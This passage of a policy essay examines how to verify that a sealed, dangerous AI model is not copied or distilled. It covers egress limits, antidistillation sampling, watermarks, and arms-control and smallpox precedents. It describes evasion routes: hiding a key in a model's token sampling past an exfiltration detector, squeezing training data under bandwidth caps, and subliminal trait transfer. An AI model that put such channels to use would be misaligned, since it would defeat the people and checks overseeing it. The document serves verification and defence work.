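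The student's performance did not come entirely from the teacher. The *s1* software also controlled how long the student reasoned, by cutting its reasoning off or by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. Accuracy rose with reasoning time, but this may not have been a skill learned from the teacher. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern in models that had learned from no teacher, and traced it mainly to the loss of accuracy from cutting the reasoning short.

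A thousand examples can't contain much new knowledge, so they probably work by training a student model to use knowledge it already has. This makes verification harder, because a developer sealing a dangerous model usually also has an older model that is nearly as good and could serve as the student.

Even fewer examples can teach a narrow task. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), three student models with 0.6 billion weights each learned to summarize and classify articles. Two of them learned from 401 articles labeled by teachers with 8 billion weights. One of these teachers reasoned step by step, and its student wrote the best summaries, scoring 75.1. The third student had a teacher with 120 billion weights and extra synthetic data. It scored 71.0 on summaries but did best on classification, with 66.3 against 55.3 and 57.8 for the other two.

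### Where distillation falls short

A student can be too small to learn what its teacher does. In one experiment in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a model inside a program that called it between 3 and 85 times per problem. The teacher improved almost every time the researchers allowed more calls, but its student, with 1.7 billion weights, showed no clear trend. Longer training and different data mixes did not close the gap, but a student with 4 billion weights outperformed the teacher.

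*Beyond Imitation* (2026) points to the same conclusion. It measured how often student models could take over a reasoning trace partway through and complete it successfully. The average was 71 percent for a student with 0.6 billion weights and 92 percent for one with 4 billion. Most of the improvement came on the traces that were hardest for the smallest student. Size limits of this kind would hardly constrain a state, since a single server can hold a student many times larger than these.

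Skill in harder subjects transfers less well. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on traces from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. On grade-school word problems, the DeepSeek teacher scored 87 percent and the Llama student 57 percent. On competition mathematics, the teacher scored 62 percent and the student 15 percent.

A good test score can also hide losses elsewhere. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers too often assume a student model that matches its teacher on the main test has kept the underlying ability. These losses should give a verifier only limited reassurance, because a cheat may want just one ability.

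### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even when those outputs never mention the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats as well. The effect appeared in several OpenAI models and in a small Qwen model, and another group found it in a Gemma model.

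As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute training method that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect may be less general than it first seemed. The experiments also concern preferences, and passing on chemistry skills through lists of numbers would be a much stronger result. Still, a reviewer who read every number in such a list would find nothing to object to.

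### Distillation of commercial models

Companies already report industrial-scale distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade work against a rubric. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

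By September the numbers were much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The operators used more than 3,500 accounts and reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Some labs also bought transcripts from resellers who had secretly saved their customers' conversations.

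The US government made similar accusations that month in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory says six named companies took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of its details are doubtful. For example, its list of models that DeepSeek had used by mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which didn't come out until August and September.

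### The dispute over how much it helped

Few people deny that the companies collected the data, but experts disagree about how much it improved their models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that the benefit is large because competitive firms would not otherwise make the effort. It acknowledges that measuring the benefit would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

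CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. A third of this would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers used to train DeepSeek-R1, not "orders of magnitude" more, as CNAS says. The exchanges were also divided very unevenly. DeepSeek made about 1 percent of them, or roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length.

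The estimate comes from Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thinks the benefit of distillation is shrinking. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says that distilled examples help most when a model enters a new field. They give the model a start, but the developer still has to do a lot of reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of the final performance. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher.

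The US agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks that, given the timing, Fable 5 probably had no influence as a teacher. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models. This supports the claim that somebody collected such data but doesn't show how useful the data was.

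The small experiments are a better guide to sealed models than the commercial campaigns, which involved millions of requests to services open to the public. An agreement could easily forbid that volume.

### The arithmetic of an egress limit

A cap on outgoing data, or *egress limit*, can hold back a terabyte of weights for years and still let a training set through. The time needed to send *N* tokens is

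*t* = *N* × *b* / *R*,

where *b* is the number of bits per token and *R* is the limit in bits per second. The table assumes a very strict limit of 1 kilobit per second and 2 bytes (16 bits) per token, which requires some compression.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens each | 5 million tokens | 22 hours |
| 59,000 such traces | 295 million tokens | 55 days |
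| A large set of examples | 1 billion tokens | 6 months |
| As many example answers as DeepSeek-R1 learned from | 6.4 billion tokens | 3 years |
| The February campaigns against Claude, as estimated | 150–400 billion tokens | 76–203 years |
| The weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 250 years |

The limit would stop a campaign like the one Anthropic described, which by the highest estimate moved almost as much data as the weights contain. But a set of examples as large as the one in *s1* could leave in a day. Even the larger pool from which *s1* chose its examples could leave in less than two months, and a cheat who could choose the examples inside the data center would not need to send the whole pool.

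A useful service would also need a limit higher than one kilobit per second, which is about 62 tokens per second, enough for one or two busy users. The research group in the earlier example, which needed 1,000 tokens per second, would collect a billion tokens in under 12 days.

Training the student takes little compute. A common rule of thumb is that training requires about six operations per weight per token, so a student with 32 billion weights and a billion tokens would need about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Sixteen H100s could perform these in roughly eight hours. MIRI's draft agreement exempts clusters of that size from monitoring, and it caps further training of older models at 500 times as many operations as the student needs.

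*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes a much tighter limit for the most capable models. A weaker "gateway" model would write all the text that users see and put questions to the strong model, which could answer with only a few bits. Text compresses far better than weights, so defenders can lower the limit a long way before users suffer. But a link of 1 kilobit per second could still carry 8.6 million ten-bit answers a day, and whether a student model could learn much from them is an open question.

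### Results, code and designs

Some outputs are dangerous even without distillation. If a sealed model doing permitted research finds a better way to train AI systems, a short description of the method can leave within minutes even under the strictest of these limits, and the recipient can apply it to another model. The rules on smallpox address a similar problem by restricting the virus's DNA as well as the virus.

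Code written by a model can also carry some of its ability. In *Program Distillation* (2026), a language model writes programs that do a task without it. Stronger models proposed better programs when the proposer was the only model changed and the same model ran the experiments. A permitted coding job could therefore leave behind software that keeps some of the sealed model's skill on a narrow task and needs no AI chips to run.

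Security measures that save bandwidth can make it harder to control what a sealed model gives away. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a protected model could send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside would carry out. This works well against weight theft. But if the concern is research toward superintelligence, the plans may be the most valuable thing the model produces.

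Someone can leak a very small secret by hiding it in a model's ordinary answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a check that can run after every answer while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. The check quickly caught senders who did not know the random seed used to choose the model's words. But some who knew the seed, and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token, escaped detection for 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key fits into about 8,500 tokens.

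### Short answers and hidden reasoning

Restricting a model to short, structured answers works best when the permitted task is narrow. Student models trained on the 401 labeled articles learned to summarize and sort similar articles, which gives little away if the agreement already allows that task. Grading is an exception because a developer can use a one-bit verdict of "right" or "wrong" as the score in reinforcement learning. CNAS thinks a strong grader is valuable when the work is hard to judge, such as converting a large program to another language. Lambert doubts that it helps much. Until somebody measures this, an agreement should treat grading another model's work as a separate use that needs its own permission.

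Commercial developers already hide their models' full reasoning because it makes good training material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who extracted some hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking any encryption. Allouah and colleagues found that student models also gained some ability from the summaries that commercial models show in place of their reasoning.

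In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defenses had reduced distillers' data collection by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. One measure stops new customers of several models from editing earlier parts of a conversation around a block of hidden reasoning, though Anthropic acknowledges that such editing also has legitimate uses.

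A 99 percent reduction matters a great deal to a company worried about competitors, but it offers less assurance about a sealed model. One percent of 151 million exchanges is still about 1.5 million, and *s1* used a thousand examples. Unlike its customers, Anthropic can also read Claude's hidden reasoning on its own servers, so hiding a sealed model's reasoning from its owner would require the jointly controlled hardware described earlier.

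### Query caps and output review

Usage caps on individual accounts have limited value when one operator can open many accounts. The accounts in the February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

A sealed model can avoid this problem because all its requests pass through a few guarded cables, so inspectors can cap the total and ignore who sent them. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend a one-in, one-out rule, under which every outgoing message must match an incoming request. The cap alone would prevent distillation only if it were very low, because a site that allowed 1,000 requests a day could produce a dataset as large as that of *s1* in one day. But even that cap could stop a commercial-scale campaign, since 16 million exchanges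 would take 44 years.

Reviewers can look for the patterns that distillation leaves. Anthropic notes that a request for a careful data analysis looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive with the same structure. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reports that OpenAI looks for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Companies also rely on payment details and internet addresses, but these would not help an inspector because the suspect is the model's owner.

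Patterns are hard to see in a small sample. A thousand varied mathematics problems with full solutions might be a training set or a week's ordinary work at a research institute. Reviewers would struggle to judge the purpose, as they do with any other logged request. They could reduce the risk by releasing only final results and keeping the full solutions on site, where colleagues could check them.

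### Altering the answers to spoil training

A defender can also change the answers so that they remain useful to people but teach a student less. The US agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. Allouah and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. *Antidistillation sampling* (ADS) estimates how much each possible next token would help a student and steers the teacher away from the most helpful ones. Their own cheaper method, *Product-of-Experts* (PoE), mixes the teacher's choices with those of a small model standing in for the student. It picks each token with a probability proportional to

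*P*(teacher)^(1 − γ) × *P*(small model)^γ.

The higher γ is, the more the answers resemble what the small model could have written itself.

Earlier tests of such defenses assumed a *passive* student, which learns equally from every answer. Allouah and colleagues added an *adaptive* one, which gives each answer a weight proportional to

*e*^(η*v*),

where *v* estimates how much the answer would help the student and η sets how strongly it favors the best ones.

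| Test | Defense | Teacher's score | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Word problems | ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Word problems | PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| Competition mathematics | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| Competition mathematics | ADS | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| Competition mathematics | PoE | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

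ADS seemed to cut the student's score on word problems by 23 points, but it cut the adaptive student's score by only about 5. The teacher's score also fell by about 5 points, so the drop in quality was about as large for legitimate users as for the distiller. The adaptive student only reweighted answers it already had. A distiller who also chose the questions or rewrote the answers would probably recover more.

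The experiments used small models, and better defenses may follow. But deliberately making answers worse is more suitable for a company dealing with suspicious customers than for an agreement that permits a model to be used for medical research, because a worse answer could harm someone. Both sides of the agreement would also have to trust whoever altered the answers.

### Tracing one model's descent from another

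Even if distillation is hard to prevent, a verifier might be able to recognize the student afterwards. Allouah and colleagues mention watermarks and "antidistillation fingerprinting" as methods for tracing it. A watermark makes the teacher slightly favor certain tokens according to a secret rule. A student trained on enough of that text may acquire the same bias, and someone who knows the rule can test for it. Subliminal learning suggests that a verifier might also give the sealed model a harmless, unusual preference and look for it in suspect models. If subliminal learning does depend on LoRA, a cheat could avoid transferring the preference by training the student another way.

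A cruder clue to distillation is that some Chinese models' outputs identify them as Claude, which Lambert attributes to a phrase picked up from training text. This is poor evidence of who did the distilling, because a developer can train on the outputs of an open model that was itself trained on Claude's. CNAS expects abilities to spread between Chinese developers in this way. A verifier who found traces of a sealed model in a student model would likewise have to rule out that they came from outputs the agreement had allowed someone to publish.

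Testing whether one model was derived from another also requires access to the suspect model. Inspectors could query a model that a company sells or publishes, and a cheat might not release a distilled student for fear that inspectors would recognize it. But they could not test a student that runs only on a hidden server.

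## What arms inspectors have learned about proving that nothing is hidden

Weapons inspectors have spent decades trying to establish that countries have nothing left to declare, with mixed results. American inspectors outside a Soviet missile plant could be nearly certain what left it. In South Africa, inspectors became fairly sure that no uranium was missing. Iraq had destroyed its weapons but could not convince others that it had. Syria handed over a large stockpile of chemical weapons but hid part of its program.

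### One gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union had assembled one of them, the SS-20, at a plant in Votkinsk, which kept making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so the United States wanted to see what left the plant.

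*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the traffic leaving it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The American inspectors could examine vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, X-ray part of a missile inside its container, and have a few containers opened each year. The banned SS-20 was about 16 meters long, so they didn't need to search the factory or learn how the permitted missile worked.

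Inspectors watching one gate could not detect missiles elsewhere. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23s, another banned type, which the Soviet Union had supplied before the INF Treaty and never declared. In 2014, thirteen years after the treaty's inspections ended, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

A data center that inspectors have guarded since before training began is the closest AI equivalent to Votkinsk. Votkinsk is an encouraging precedent for such a site, although a pocket drive leaving the site would be much harder to detect than a 16-meter missile.

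### South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. The declaration did not mention a weapons program, according to the Belfer Center. Other governments suspected there was one and asked the IAEA to check that the declaration was complete. In March 1993, sixteen months after inspections began, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and destroyed them before joining the treaty.

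The weapons were gone, but the uranium in them still existed, and inspectors could weigh it. Nuclear Engineering International describes this kind of bookkeeping as the IAEA's basic method, with seals and cameras as a supplement. The amount missing from a site is

missing = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

An enrichment plant is harder to audit because it turns natural uranium into a small amount of weapons-grade material and a large amount of waste. If *F* is the quantity of natural uranium fed in, the plant can produce

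*P* = *F* × (*x*(feed) − *x*(waste)) / (*x*(product) − *x*(waste)),

where each *x* is the share of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Suppose a plant processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium (0.711 percent uranium-235) into a product of 90 percent. If the waste contained 0.4 percent, the plant made 347 kilograms. If the waste contained only 0.3 percent, the plant made 458 kilograms. By the IAEA's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per weapon, that small difference in the waste is worth four bombs.

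Inspectors therefore needed the plants' old operating records. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three IAEA officials, describe how inspectors compared these with accounting records from the same period and analyzed the material. The inspectors needed South Africa's help to enter closed plants and find old files. After de Klerk's announcement, the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to the team, which spent further months on the records. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) reports that South Africa also invited the agency to every site connected with the former program. The inspectors eventually concluded that the declared quantity of weapons-grade uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

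"Consistent" is weaker than "proved" because every measurement has some error. But to hide enough uranium for several bombs, a government would have had to falsify years of daily records so that they still matched the waste in the drums. This kind of accounting doesn't work for weights, because copying a file removes nothing from the original.

### Iraq, which had nothing left to show

After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to give them up under supervision. Iraq declared some of them, but that summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest and hid many of the records. It admitted part of this in 1992 but denied until 1995 that it had ever produced biological weapons.

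Inspectors in Iraq could check its Scud missiles against a known total because they knew how many the Soviet Union had supplied. By digging up wreckage and checking records of past launches, they accounted for 817 of 819. Anthrax was much harder to account for. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 liters and poured it away in 1991, and it offered to have the amount in the soil measured. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council in March 2003 that even a good measurement would not settle how much Iraq had produced.

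The best-placed witness did not settle whether Iraq was hiding weapons either. Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan in August 1995 and told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed the weapons, which turned out to be largely true. But his defection also prompted Iraq to hand over a huge collection of documents. These exposed so many of Iraq's earlier lies that its true statements became harder to believe.

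Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding a stockpile. The American government took the gaps in Iraq's account as evidence of concealment and invaded. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, found only scattered old munitions and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

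The search formula shows why 700 clean inspections changed so few minds. A government that was 90 percent sure weapons were hidden, and thought the inspectors had a 50 percent chance of finding any that existed, would still have been 82 percent sure after they found none.

An AI developer that deletes a dangerous model before inspectors arrive could not prove it had kept no copies, even if it acted in good faith, just as Iraq could not prove it had destroyed its weapons. Negotiators should therefore forbid unsupervised deletion. The developer should stop using the model, leave the drives where they are, and preserve every log and purchase record until inspectors can watch the drives being wiped.

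### Syria's changing declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of these left the country in June 2014. The disarmament was genuine, but the declaration, though accurate about what it listed, was incomplete.

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, set up a team in 2014 to look for gaps in it. Samples from a research site contained traces of nerve agent chemicals that Syria had not declared there. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration, but its new explanations often raised new questions. In 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation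 held the Syrian government responsible. By late 2024, inspectors had resolved only seven of 26 outstanding issues.

Most of the remaining obstacles to inspecting Syria's chemical weapons program lasted until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let inspectors in, and in 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have played some part in the program, several times the number Assad had declared.

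Iraq and Syria both left things out of their declarations, changed their stories when inspectors confronted them, and obstructed visits. Yet Iraq had no stockpile by 2003, while Syria kept part of its program. Evasive behavior is therefore a poor guide to whether anything is left. The chemical traces in Syria were much better evidence, and they existed because making nerve agents contaminates the equipment.

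### What a missing file leaves behind

Some of the evidence that helped in these cases has an equivalent for weights, but the equivalents mostly show that a model existed.

| Evidence | Use in weapons inspections | Nearest equivalent for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Production and supply records | Balanced South Africa's uranium and Iraq's Scuds | Training logs, which list the checkpoints but not later copies |
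| Physical residue | Exposed undeclared chemicals in Syria | Data left on a drive, unless someone overwrites or shreds it |
| Testimony | Led to Iraq's hidden documents | Staff who copied, moved or ran the model |
| Time | Brought more of Syria's omissions to light | Helps only if somebody uses the copy or talks about it |
| Cooperation | Opened closed plants and old files in South Africa | Works the same way, but cannot show that no copy exists |

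Access logs are the closest equivalent to an enrichment plant's operating records. Companies already use software that records which files employees open and blocks suspicious transfers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests putting such software on researchers' work devices and letting outside inspectors oversee it. The proposal is aimed at banned research, but the same records could show who read a checkpoint and where it went. The company could also give the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, so the verifier could detect later tampering.

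The logs must date from before anyone had a reason to cheat. They will contain many legitimate reads of the weights, because a server loads the whole model each time it restarts, so one extra load could be maintenance or theft. An inspector would look for a load on a machine that never served a customer.

Inventories of storage hardware could help too. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI version of each of 24 IAEA tools. One is the itemized list of nuclear material that every facility must submit. The AI version would list all the hardware in a data center, including chips, memory and drives. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no authority can demand such a list. The paper gives a high rating to a public database of news, company announcements and shipping data, because independent researchers could start one without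 permission.

Even a good inventory of drives would not be accurate enough. Suppose a company bought 10,000 drives and inspectors found 9,997. A nuclear accountant might accept a 0.03 percent discrepancy, but each of the three missing drives could hold an entire model.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal a copy of the weights that emits no signal, so they matter more for verifying weights than for verifying missiles. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims about AI, and both have strong precedents. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff.

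Scher would also reward and protect informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar fund could reward reports of hidden models, and other countries could offer asylum to informants and their families. Officials from a researcher's own country might sit in on interviews to prevent abuse, but their presence could also discourage the researcher from speaking up.

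How well this works depends on how many people know the secret. If *n* people know, and each has an independent chance *r* of revealing it in any year, the chance that it comes out within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*nt*).

If each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of exposing it each year, one person who has hidden a drive has about a 90 percent chance of keeping the secret for ten years. Twenty people who run the model on hidden servers have only a 13 percent chance. The 1 percent figure is invented, and a state that picks loyal staff and threatens their families could push the rate much lower. Running a copy takes technicians, electricity and users, so interviews should work much better for finding a copy in use than one in storage.

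An engineer who admits making a copy also gives inspectors something to look for, but an engineer's denial doesn't rule out copies made by others. Scher proposes that companies submit regular statements of compliance signed by at least five employees from different divisions. A company that cheated would then have to persuade more people to lie or keep the signers from finding out, and it could easily hide a single drive from them.

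The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would go further by letting an international agency interview researchers, track where they work and live, and place auditors inside risky organizations. Scher also considers polygraphs, which the CIA and NSA use on all their staff even though scientists have not established that they screen people reliably. A failed test might justify a closer look at someone, but nobody should rely on a pass as evidence of honesty.

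### Intelligence and challenge inspections

Arms control treaties have long relied on each side monitoring the other by its own means. Scher points out that agreements from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 explicitly allow this monitoring and forbid interference with it. In a database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interfering with such monitoring and seven against concealment, all in treaties between two parties. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could copy these clauses, but a worldwide treaty that included them would have no precedent in the database.

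Satellites cannot see a drive in a safe, but spies could intercept messages about a hidden model, and financial investigators could look for unexplained chip rentals or hiring. Scher also suggests stings in which agents pose as a secret project that wants to recruit researchers or to rent or buy chips. Each successful sting would make real conspirators more suspicious of one another.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice *challenge inspection* of any site in another member state, and that state may not refuse. According to Scher, no country has used this right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that governments avoid such challenges when the suspected country has a powerful protector. For AI, they propose that an unusual pattern in computing or electricity use should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

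Automatic triggers could work for a hidden data center, but a stored copy of the weights produces no unusual pattern, so inspectors would need a tip and then a search. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, issue warrants covering buildings, files and computers. The warrant would have to name a place, and the owner of a portable drive could move it elsewhere in a few minutes. Challenge inspections are therefore better suited to finding the servers that run a copy than to finding the copy itself.

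### Counting chips instead of copies

Instead of searching for a hidden copy of the weights, inspectors could try to block access to the chips needed to run it. Chips are physical objects, so the accounting used for nuclear material works for them, though it fails for files. The number of hidden chips is the number factories have produced, minus those destroyed and those inspectors have located.

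The chip supply chain is narrow enough that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Once no new chips can be diverted, inspectors have to find the old hidden ones only once, and hidden chips that break are hard to replace.

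Old chips are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to small and unknown owners. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI had identified data centers holding only 15 percent of the chips, though it was looking only for the largest data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the missing chips and leave about a million unaccounted for.

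The AI Futures Project's Plan A is more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Epoch AI traced 78 percent to owners, but governments can demand records it never saw, so a much higher figure is reasonable.

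But customer records identify only the first buyer, and a chip may have changed hands since. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China. If China joined the agreement but chose to hide some of these chips, American sales records would be little help in finding them.

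### What the missing 1.5 percent could do

Of today's 20.2 million chips, 1.5 percent is about 300,000. At the speeds used earlier, that many H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. They would also draw about 300 megawatts, so putting them in one place would create the kind of site that satellites find.

Spreading chips out makes them hard to find but also much less useful for training, because they have to keep exchanging updates. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that the largest successful training run on scattered hardware reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. That record will probably improve, but for now dispersal is an obstacle to secret training.

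If inspectors missed 300,000 H100s, those chips could run almost 19,000 copies of a finished one-terabyte model, at sixteen chips per copy, in thousands of buildings. A dangerous project that needed only 1,000 copies would need 16,000 chips. To rule that out by counting chips, inspectors would have to find more than 99.9 percent of the world's supply.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret program with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Its plan uses that decade for safety research. But the estimate assumes that the program must develop its own dangerous AI. A cheat who had kept the weights of a dangerous model would already have done that work, and could need only the time it takes to load them.

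The 98.5 percent figure is therefore much more reassuring if governments agree before anyone trains such a model. Once one exists, keeping track of chips can only limit how many copies of it a cheat runs.

### How far the comparison holds

Critics of the nuclear comparison usually start with dual use. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian purpose, whereas the same GPUs can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They add that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW also earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

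These objections are better arguments against copying a treaty wholesale than against borrowing its methods. Better pay would solve the hiring problem at a trivial cost compared with a data center. Dual use also matters less for deletion, since the inspector only has to know whether a particular model is gone. Krawec argues that the IAEA works because it compares what a state declares with what inspectors measure and what outside sources reveal. That method doesn't depend on radioactivity. To go undetected, a false inventory of drives would have to agree with purchase records, access logs and the recollections of staff.

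More fundamentally, all four weapons cases involved physical objects, while model weights are data. Inspectors could dig up a Scud, and a hidden SS-20 would have remained a single missile. Smallpox virus is closer to model weights, which can be copied, because anyone with a sample and a laboratory can grow more.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a problem that even perfect instruments would not solve. Access that reassures one side also exposes the other's secrets, so the inspected side restricts it. The restrictions leave doubts, opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better AI analysis makes this worse because it can extract more secrets from the same data. Daley recommends that the parties jointly test instruments that reveal only whether a rule was broken, and do so before negotiating positions harden. Scientists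 from several countries did such joint testing for nuclear test detection, but it took two decades.

Governments also have to decide how much doubt to accept, because technology can't settle that question. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the two sides signed that year didn't ban underground tests, which were the ones that would have required on-site inspections.

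## The smallpox repositories as a test case for sealed storage

Smallpox virus is the closest existing parallel to a sealed AI model. It is dangerous, takes up little space and can be copied. Since 1984, only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, have had permission to keep it. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects both laboratories and must approve every research project that uses the live virus. This arrangement has survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and, so far, the American withdrawal from WHO, but it has never established that nobody else has the virus.

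### From about 75 laboratories to two

Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. A worldwide vaccination campaign ended its natural spread in 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, declared the disease eradicated. By then the only known samples of the virus were in laboratory freezers.

In the mid-1970s WHO surveyed governments and laboratories and counted about 75 laboratories that still had the smallpox virus, *variola*. It had no power to seize samples, so it asked laboratories to destroy them or send them to one of a few approved centers. It turned down some laboratories that wanted to become approved centers. In 1977 it rejected an application from the virologist Henry Bedson at the University of Birmingham in England, partly over safety concerns.

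In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above Bedson's laboratory, fell ill with smallpox, and she died a month later. An official inquiry found that Bedson had told WHO that the laboratory's work with the virus was declining, when it had increased because he wanted to finish before the laboratory closed. WHO inspectors had told Bedson that the building did not meet their standards but had recommended only a few changes in procedure. A British advisory group had inspected the laboratory twice and recommended both times that the research continue. Investigators never established how the virus reached Parker.

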